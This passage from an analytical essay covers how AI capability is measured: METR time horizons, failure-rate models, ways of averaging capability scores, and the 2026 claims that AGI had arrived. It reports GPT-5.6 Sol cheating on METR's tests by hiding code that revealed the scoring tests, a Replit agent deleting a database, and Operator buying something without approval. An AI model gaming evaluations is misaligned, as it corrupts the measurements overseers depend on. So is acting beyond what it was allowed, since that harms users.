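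Checking can also make an unreliable system useful. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, in which a person reviews the output before it takes effect, from automation, in which nobody does. They argue that coding assistants are popular despite their mistakes because people review the output, and that reliability standards should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant but unacceptable when nobody reviews its work.

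How much checking is worth doing depends again on the cost of an error. Return to the system that is right 99% of the time and makes silent errors worth $100,000. If a person reviews every task for $50 and catches 90% of the errors, the average cost falls from $1,000 to

$50 + 0.01 × 0.10 × $100,000 = $150

If the reviewer has stopped paying attention and catches only 20% of errors, the cost per task is $850. If an error costs only $1,000, the unchecked system loses an average of $10 a task, so a $50 review costs more than it can save.

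Review can prevent damage only if it happens before the agent acts and the agent cannot skip it. A person who read the Replit agent's activity log afterward could not have stopped it from deleting the database. Operator was supposed to ask before buying anything, but it completed a purchase without asking. A safer design would put the check outside the agent, for example in a payment system that rejects any purchase the user hasn't approved.

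## Task length and whether the dimensions can be separated

Several of the studies above sort tasks by how long a person would need to do them. METR turns this idea into a single score, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a system completes in half of its attempts. The score depends on depth, autonomy, persistence and reliability together, which raises the question of whether they can be measured separately.

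### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.
2. METR runs an AI agent six times on each task, with nobody helping. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for cheating.
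3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the task's length, t: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t. A better agent has a higher α, and β is how much success falls with each doubling of length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

If α is 4, β is 0.5 and t is in minutes, the curve crosses 50% at 2⁸ = 256 minutes and 80% at about 37 minutes. The same agent therefore has a horizon of over four hours or under 40 minutes, depending on the success rate required.

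The horizon isn't the agent's running time or the longest task it can finish, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* loosely describes it as the latter. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Depth affects the score because tasks that take experts longer are usually harder. Autonomy matters because nobody answers the agent's questions, and persistence matters because an agent debugging a large program has to remember what it has already tried. Reliability matters because the score is measured at a chosen success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better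 reasoning and tool use.

Two agents can therefore have the same four-hour horizon for different reasons. One may write excellent code but lose track of its plan on longer tasks. The other may never lose track but lack the expertise that half the four-hour tasks require, so better memory would help only the first.

### The series so far, and where the tasks run out

Most of the values below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR added the last one in May 2026.

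| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has been faster lately, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

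The individual values are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the agent mostly fails, and few remain. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take a person 16 hours or longer. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

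The human times are uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

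Equal steps on the chart aren't equally hard, either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR has found that horizons in other fields have grown similarly but differ greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. The measure hardly works for understanding video, where METR found little connection between how long a task takes humans and how often AI succeeds at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study that found this connection weak across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

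METR updated its tests in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America reports that the new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

Harder tasks won't settle how to count cheating. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. METR (2026) calculated three horizons from the same attempts:

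| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Part of the problem is that they measure different things. Counting cheating as failure penalizes a model for breaking rules, which is a matter of reliability, even if it could have solved the task honestly. Discarding those attempts comes closer to measuring ability alone, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed.

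### Errors that accumulate over steps

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose a task consists of many ten-minute steps, the agent has a 98% chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent completes an hour-long task with probability 0.98⁶, or 89%. For a task of about 34 steps, or five hours and 43 minutes, the probability falls to 50%.

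The failure rate in this model is constant, so each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive element:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and T₅₀ is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

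Under the model, the 80% horizon should also be 32% of the 50% horizon for every agent, because setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = T₅₀ × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5. METR's estimates don't fit this ratio well.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 9% |
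| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | At most 19% |

Ord had only the first row when he proposed the model, and he reasonably thought 25% was close enough to the model's prediction given the noise. The later results are harder to reconcile with the model. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was much longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but its 80% horizon was less than twice as long.

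Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The 80% horizon should then be 0.32^(1/k) of the 50% horizon, which is 15% for a typical agent and 5% for people. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is 9% of its 50% horizon, between the two. Ord had expected Opus 4.5's k to be closer to the human value, but Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other agents. Ord says he is puzzled and suspects noise.

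People's success rates may also fall more slowly than agents' on very long tasks. In METR's original data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord says a constant failure rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but his formula gives 2⁻⁸, or 0.4%, so the gap between the human results and the prediction is larger than he suggests. As he notes, the human results combine people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern even if each person's failure rate were constant.

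Differences between tasks can have the same effect on an agent's results. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. The failure rate is constant within each group, but for the two groups together the 50% horizon is about 3 hours 14 minutes and the 80% horizon is 41 minutes, a ratio of 21%. The failure rate seems to fall with task length because the agent fails most of the harder tasks early, and the longer tasks it still completes are nearly all from the easier group.

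*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this problem is general. When the failure rate appears to fall, a curve of success against task length can't show whether the rate within each task falls, stays constant or rises. Repeating the same task gives some of the missing information. If the failure rate within a task is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task should be as hard as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind, because both require getting through two hours of work. For the strongest models in METR's data, two successes were only about as hard as one success on a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long.

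This would suggest that the failure rate rises during a task, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones. But the result depends on which data Zhao used. In METR's older release, it held for all five of the strongest models when he compared runs from different batches. In the newer one, it held for three of five. When he used only tasks that METR had timed people on, it held for none of the ten strongest models. Zhao also has to assume that a four-hour task is like a two-hour task that goes on longer. If four-hour tasks are harder for AI from the first minute, the same numbers don't show whether errors accumulate.

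Whether an agent succeeds seems to depend heavily on which task it gets. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of pairings of an agent with a task, the agent either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. If only length mattered and each attempt were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Ord's original model, in which an agent is equally likely to make a mistake at any moment, fits this result poorly.

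The choice of model matters most at very high success rates. For Opus 4.5, the constant-rate model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while the two-parameter version with k at 0.6 gives 15 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord considers horizons at this level deeply uncertain.

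### The case for a single number

Some researchers would object that separate scales are unnecessary because models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others. In factor analysis terms, one common factor, general capability, would account for most of the variation between models. Other scores would then add little information, just as a student's grade in a sixth science course would add little to the grades from the first five.

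The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, applies this idea using item-response theory, a method examiners developed to compare students who take different tests. In the simplest version, each model has one ability score and each task has one difficulty score, and the difference between them determines the chance of success. Researchers choose the scores that best fit all the results together. The index can therefore combine many benchmarks and keep rising after one of them becomes saturated. However, Nguyen and Fithian point out that its units, unlike METR's hours, have no everyday meaning.

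They also found some support for the common-factor view. They gave each model a single ability score based on METR's tasks and rescaled it, and the result was almost identical to METR's chart. So within software work, the time horizon behaves much like one general ability score. This is less informative about other fields because all the tasks came from one suite.

A single index is useful for measuring speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR used the Epoch index and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Estimating this rate from five separate scores would be much harder. METR notes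 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

However, scores can rise together without measuring the same thing. In a primary school, taller children know more words, because both height and vocabulary increase with age. Benchmark results that span GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra have the same problem, since newer models are better at almost everything. A fairer test is to compare models of about the same age.

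Models' rankings often reverse from one measure to another. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 on the professional workflows in *Agents' Last Exam*, but Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5 had a larger budget on the second test, which may explain part of the gap. In the programming study described in the section on reliability, Claude Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once, but GPT-6 Astra had more tasks that it solved on every attempt. A single ability score per model can't explain the second reversal, because both counts come from the same attempts at the same tasks. The numbers of tasks were small, though.

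A single model's scores also vary with the kind of work. METR found that agents did substantially worse when graders judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also scored below people at rating philosophical arguments. Newsroom America contrasts these results with continued exponential progress on some of METR's other tests.

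METR's research on costs seems to support the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. People need roughly 16 hours for each 1%, so GPT-5's failure is about what we would expect from its three-hour time horizon.

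Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of research tasks OpenAI's models complete inside the company, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Work inside a company is messier than a benchmark, and employees choose which tasks to hand over, so the two task lengths may not measure the same thing. That supports the case against treating either as a measure of general ability.

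The common factor is real enough to help compare generations of models, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two current models for a particular job or for predicting how a model will do on work unlike the benchmark tasks.

### What an experiment can vary separately

Testers can set three of the five dimensions as conditions of a test. They can change the field of work (breadth), how much help the agent gets (autonomy), and how much it can carry forward from earlier work (persistence). They can vary each one while keeping the other two fixed, provided they account for any helper who reminds the agent of its instructions, since those reminders also serve as memory.

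Depth and reliability are results that testers measure. Testers can't set an agent to be 80% consistent, but they can change the field, the help or the memory and see how depth and reliability respond. At least to this extent, an experiment can therefore separate every pair of dimensions except depth and reliability, which is nine of the ten pairs.

The tenth pair, depth and reliability, is only partly separable. If an agent succeeds on 50% of attempts, its chance of succeeding twice on the same task can be anywhere from 25% to 50%, depending on whether it keeps failing the same tasks. If it succeeds on 99% of attempts, the range is only 98% to 99%, so consistency can't vary much once average success is nearly perfect. Agents at that level can still differ in how serious their remaining errors are and how well they warn about them.

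Researchers could test this with a set of simulated projects. Zhao proposes observing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs and planted errors, and this approach could be extended to help and memory. Suppose researchers prepare 20 bookkeeping projects and 20 software projects, each of which takes a skilled person eight hours. They check the agent's work at the points a skilled person would reach after one, two, four and eight hours. Each longer task is therefore a continuation of the shorter ones.

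Half the runs keep the agent's full history, and the other half start a new session after each hour's worth of work, with only a handoff note carried over. In half the runs of each kind, a simulated client answers questions but never corrects mistakes or repeats earlier instructions. With ten runs of every combination, the experiment needs 40 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 1,600 runs. That is slightly more than the 1,368 runs METR needs to try each of its 228 tasks six times.

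In an invented example, the agent, working without help, passes 95% of one-hour checks with its full history and 94% with notes. After eight hours, the figures are 66% and 35%. A constant hourly failure rate would predict 66% (0.95⁸) with the full history and 61% (0.94⁸) with notes. The agent does almost equally well on the one-hour checks in both conditions, so most of the eight-hour gap would come from lost context, a failure of persistence. If the gap were much wider in bookkeeping than in software, the researchers would also know that persistence depends on the field.

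The researchers could plant errors to test whether mistakes cause further mistakes. In another 800 runs, they would start the agent two hours into each project. Half the runs would start with correct work, and the other half with the same work containing one wrong entry. If the agent usually finds and fixes the entry, then a single mistake doesn't make a long task fail, whereas in Ord's model it does. If the agent builds on the wrong entry, the failure rate will rise as the project goes on.

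To attribute a difference in results to one part of the harness, researchers would have to use the same model throughout and change only one part at a time. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compared two complete agent products on the same 100 prompts. One finished 31% and the other 25%, but the products differed in too many ways for the researchers to attribute differences in their results to any one component.

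Removing an agent's history shows how much its performance depends on memory, but even a clean result wouldn't show that developers could improve memory without also improving reasoning. To learn that, researchers would need to train several versions of one model, each with extra practice at a single skill, and run the same experiment on all of them.

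## Combining the dimensions into one score or threshold

Many people want a single score or a clear pass or fail, even if researchers can measure the five dimensions separately. Anyone who produces one has to decide whether a system's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. An ordinary average lets strengths fully offset weaknesses, while a rule that sets a minimum for every dimension doesn't allow this at all.

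### From the average to the weakest dimension

Suppose each dimension has a score from 0 to 1. System A scores 0.9 on breadth, depth, autonomy and reliability but 0.1 on persistence. System B scores 0.74 on all five. Both average 0.74, even though A forgets almost everything and B has no serious weakness.

The generalized mean is a family of averages that covers the ground between these two approaches:

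M_p = ((1/n) · Σ xᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of scores, xᵢ is the i-th score, and p is a number the evaluator chooses. A lower p gives low scores more weight.

| p | Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean, the ordinary average | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Near 0 | Geometric mean, the nth root of all the scores multiplied together | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.35 | 0.74 |
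| Very negative | Close to the lowest score | 0.10 | 0.74 |

The choice of p also affects which improvements raise the score most. If A's persistence rises from 0.1 to 0.2, its arithmetic mean rises by 0.02, the same as if its breadth rose from 0.9 to 1. The geometric mean rises to 0.67 with the persistence gain but only to 0.59 with the breadth gain. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that several well-known collections of language tests use the arithmetic mean by default, and that a developer can climb such a ranking most easily by training on the few tests where its model can gain most.

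The right p depends on whether one ability can substitute for another in the work. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) note that careful planning can make up for a poor memory for future tasks, but excellent spatial reasoning can't make up for never having learned to operate a car. They use the geometric mean by default when matching AI systems to jobs, and treat p as an assumption about the decision rather than a fact about the system. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026) cites similar advice for country rankings, where a simple weighted sum assumes every dimension can fully replace every other.

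Choosing between arithmetic and geometric averaging often makes little difference to a ranking. When *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) ranked models by energy use, the two methods gave almost the same order. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) suggests that large disagreements between them are informative, because they show that a good average depends on strong scores offsetting a weak one. Calculating both is therefore an easy way to check for this.

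### Fourati's coherence-based measure

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies this idea to the ten ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati objects that their total, an arithmetic mean, can make a system look general even if it fails completely at something essential. Fourati instead averages M_p over values of p from −1 to 1, which equals the area under the curve of M_p against p divided by the width of that range.

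| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati's average for GPT-5 is one point above Hendrycks and colleagues' current figure.)

The low scores depend heavily on how Fourati treats zeros. A single zero, such as GPT-5's for memory storage, makes the geometric mean zero and the harmonic mean undefined. Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A floor of 1% would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the coherence score from 24% to about 36%. A floor of a billionth, which *The Token Efficiency Index* uses, would lower the geometric mean to about 8%. A 100-question memory test can't distinguish between these floors, so the exact scores mean little.

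Fourati also simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage. Its average would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. More than half of that increase would come from raising the memory score from zero to 1%, and it seems strange to give such a small improvement so much weight.

The result also depends on how finely testers divide the abilities. Fourati recalculated each of GPT-5's ten scores as a geometric mean of its narrower skills. Reasoning fell from 70% to 19%, and auditory processing fell from 60% to about 1%. Fourati concludes that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. But this method would also give an adult with no musical ability a score near zero for auditory processing, so the drop may reflect the method more than GPT-5's abilities.

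As outside support, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results of roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated tests to match. In Fourati's table of 17 benchmarks, GPT-5.1 scores 94% on one mathematics contest and 1% on a much harder one. The model's arithmetic mean across all 17 is 58% and its harmonic mean is 11%, which would rise to 28% without the harder contest. A strict average can therefore fall because a test is very hard, even if the system lacks no basic ability.

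The full curve is more useful than the coherence score because a steep fall at low values of p shows that a system is uneven. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully describe general intelligence, and that applies to the coherence score too.

### Choosing the weights

Any of these means can give some scores more weight than others. Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten abilities equally "to prioritize breadth". With equal weights, anyone can check the calculation, and nobody can adjust the weights to favor a particular system. There is also little evidence from AI systems to justify unequal weights.

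But equal weights aren't neutral. Aguilera Briones points out that psychologists developed the list of abilities long before this debate, while the weights were chosen later, for AI. The effect of equal weights also depends on how the list is divided. *From Checklists to Clusters* notes that the psychological theory behind the list groups memory storage and retrieval into one broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5's total would have been 61% instead of 57%.

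Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that equally weighted scores can have very unequal influence. Suppose every leading system scores between 0.90 and 0.92 for depth but anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 for persistence. Persistence will decide most of the ranking, even if both dimensions have a weight of 20%.

Alternatives are to borrow weights from research on human intelligence, as *From Checklists to Clusters* does, or to ask people what their work requires. Prunty and colleagues collected usable answers from 410 employees, who chose the five most important activities in their jobs, picked five mental abilities for each, and divided 100 points among them. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and memory for procedures got the most points for nearly every activity. Employees probably know their own work better than they can predict what AI will do,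 so their answers are a sensible source of weights for a particular job. The answers can't provide weights for general intelligence, because different jobs need different abilities.

Reynolds points out that weights also depend on the range of scores being considered. A company might give up a lot of breadth to raise reliability from 90% to 99% but very little to raise it from 99.99% to 99.999%, so no single weight for reliability describes both preferences.

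### How units change an average

Before averaging the dimensions, testers have to put them on the same scale. Depth might be measured as a percentile, autonomy in minutes of supervision, and persistence as a half-life in days. A system with a half-life of 30 days scores 0.5 for persistence if full marks require 60 days, but 0.08 if they require a year.

A linear scale can also hide important progress. When a system's success rate rises from 99% to 99.9%, it makes a tenth as many errors. But if the success rate is one of five equally weighted scores, the average rises by less than 0.2 percentage points.

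*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a common way to convert scores:

z = (s − f) / (h − f)

Here s is the original score, f is a low reference score that becomes 0, and h is a high reference score that becomes 1. The Beam developers replaced the high references with scores from stronger models as their work progressed, so a model's total can fall just because its competitors improved. They warn that totals are comparable only when the references are the same.

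The choice of reference can reverse a ranking. Suppose that in an hour, system X can process 20 invoices or write two reports, while Y can process 10 invoices or write four reports. If X is the reference, X scores 1 on both tasks and Y scores 0.5 and 2, so Y has the higher arithmetic mean, 1.25. If Y is the reference, X has the higher mean by the same margin. The geometric mean is 1 for both systems either way. For this reason, *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) recommends against arithmetic and harmonic means for such comparisons.

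The geometric mean still depends on where the scale puts zero. On a test with four answers to each question, guessing gets about 25% right on average. A system that gets 40% right could score 0.40, or 0.20 if 25% counts as zero and 100% as one. On the second scale, a system that did worse than guessing would have a negative score, and the geometric mean would no longer work.

Rough ratings also cause a problem when they are averaged. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) measures generality by giving a model 1 for each domain it covers, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for none. These scores put the three levels of coverage in order, but averaging them also treats partial coverage as worth exactly half of full coverage.

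### Setting a minimum for every dimension

Setting a minimum standard for each dimension avoids much of the difficulty of combining them, because each can keep its own units. A buyer might require a half-life of at least 30 days and no more than five minutes of supervision per hour of work, without deciding how many extra days of half-life would make up for an extra minute of supervision.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* takes a similar approach, with a profile of ten abilities and no total score. According to the paper, a system below the human median on even one ability is likely to struggle with some real-world tasks, and one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many situations.

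Whether a system passes depends on where the minimums are set. If every dimension has a minimum of 0.7, B passes and A fails. If the minimum is 0.8, both fail, A on one dimension and B on all five. A company that could give A good records and someone to maintain them might reasonably prefer it. Reporting only that both systems failed would hide this option.

Measurement errors also matter more when a system has to pass several tests. Suppose a system is good enough on all five dimensions but has a 90% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Testers can reduce this problem by using larger tests or allowing "not yet known" as a result.

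### Whether intelligence is a quantity

An essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus raises the more basic objection that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. It draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it consist of smaller ones, as two meters consist of two lengths of one meter. An IQ score only describes how someone compares with other people, so a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. The essay compares IQ with the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, even though corundum is about twice as hard as topaz and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. If intelligence scores are like this, a system that scores 50% isn't necessarily halfway to general AI.

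The usual reply is that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, as they would if a common factor influenced all the scores. The essay accepts this pattern but cites a 2006 model by Han van der Maas and colleagues, in which separate abilities produce it by helping each other develop. The evidence from AI is also mixed. Reynolds cites a study of 591 models that found a strong general factor across 12 tests, but also a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks in which the main factor's share of the variation between models fell from 92% in 2023 and 2024 to 64% once reasoning models arrived.

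Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence faces the same objection, because its weights depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that changing the language can change how agents rank, and that an agent that does nothing can get almost the highest possible score.

A capability profile is meaningful even if intelligence is not a quantity. "Better than 84% of working accountants" is a rank, "38 of 240 projects" is a count, and a half-life of 30 days is a length of time. If one system is at least as good as another on every dimension and better on one, it is ahead however the dimensions are weighted. If each is better on some dimension, they can't be ranked until someone specifies what they need. Minimum requirements don't assume that intelligence is a quantity either, since testers only need to tell whether a system meets them.

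The objection is therefore much stronger against a claim like "57% of the way to AGI" than against a profile. An average can still help with prediction even if it measures no single underlying thing, but its users have to check that it predicts what they care about.

### A forecaster, a regulator and a hospital

Forecasters have the best reason to use a single score, because they need comparable numbers over time to fit a trend. The tests, weights and references have to stay fixed, and the choice of mean still affects the forecast. A straight line through GPT-4's and GPT-5's arithmetic means in Fourati's table reaches 100% in late 2028, while a line through their coherence scores reaches it in 2036. Two models aren't enough for a real forecast, but the eight-year gap comes entirely from the method of averaging. A forecaster who thinks AGI requires a minimum on every dimension should forecast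 each one separately and use the latest of the resulting dates.

A regulator usually needs thresholds, because a company has to know whether a rule applies to it. For a product that people will rely on, these can be minimum scores. To identify dangerous systems, the regulator should check whether any single ability is too high, because a system that is skilled at hacking can be dangerous even if its memory is poor. System A would fall below a limit of 0.8 on the average score, since it averages 0.74, even though it exceeds 0.8 on four dimensions. A profile would help the regulator investigate a system but wouldn't determine when a legal duty begins. A weakness of fixed thresholds is that developers can aim to score just below them.

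A hospital that wants AI to draft discharge letters can use profiles to choose a few products to try. Prunty and colleagues intend their suitability scores for this kind of shortlisting, not as a replacement for a trial, because the scores don't show whether a system meets any minimum requirement. An overall score is even less useful, since a system's skill at mathematics doesn't make up for inventing an allergy in a patient's letter.

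The hospital should base its final decision on minimum standards that it tests on its own letters. Reynolds's invented example of a law firm could serve as a model. The firm accepts a system only if no memo cites a source that nobody can find and the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of memos have a serious defect after a lawyer's review. By the same rule, one serious defect in 200 letters would be acceptable, because the true rate is probably below 2.35%. Two would leave the question open, because the upper bound would rise to 3.11%. One invented allergy would rule the system out, however good the other letters were. Even with no invented allergies in 200 letters, their true rate could be as high as 1.5%, so doctors would still have to check every letter for them.

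Reynolds also has the firm test each type of request separately, so that good results on one can't hide bad results on another. The hospital could likewise test letters from surgery and psychiatry separately. The developer can't run these tests, because only the hospital can see its patients' records and how carefully its doctors check the drafts. The hospital would also have to repeat the relevant tests whenever the developer changed the model.

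## A test case: the claim that AGI arrived in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." Both men had defined AGI before, but neither said which definition he was using.

### The announcement and the first replies

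Brockman was more careful than his closing line suggests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him predicting that people will look back and date AGI's creation to about this time, and perhaps to this model. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The Next Web (2026) points out that OpenAI's launch posts did not use the term AGI.

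A reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration. According to Huxiu, he answered that AGI no longer had anything to do with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a concept about the company's mission and spirit. Reaching AGI would previously have triggered a clause in that agreement, but the companies have since replaced the clause with a fixed term.

Brockman had come closer to defining AGI earlier in the year. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he says he is "70 to 80% there" and describes an AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though unevenly.

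Huang used a very different definition in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved AGI. He meant an agent that could create a company worth $1 billion, if only briefly, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Fortune (2026) notes that his September post didn't mention the billion-dollar test, and that no AI model has yet built such a company, alone or with one person. By his March account, AGI had arrived six months before Astra. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* adds that he described the milestone as senseless on a recent earnings call.

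Much of the excitement came from Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, achieved with a harness that preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard after seeing the result.

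ARC Prize did accept that Astra had beaten its human baseline. On average, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median player among those who finished the level. The players came from a group of about 500 members of the public. Including people who gave up would have made Astra look even better.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, replied to Huang's post the same day. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he argued that announcing AGI without first defining it confuses the debate, and that Astra still does not meet conventional definitions.

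### What researchers have tested

On September 10, the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with a long list of proposed tests. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the comparison separates direct tests of Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable evidence. It concludes that the published evidence does not yet show that Astra is AGI.

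Few of the direct results count as a pass or a fail, because most benchmarks have no pass mark. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, the test of office work in simulated business software. The best score in April was 9.9%, so this is a large improvement even if changes to the benchmark explain some of it. Astra still failed about three tasks in five. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 59.3% on *Agents' Last Exam*, where the leading agent in June got full credit on 24% of the public tasks. The 59.3% and 24% figures may not use the same scoring rule.

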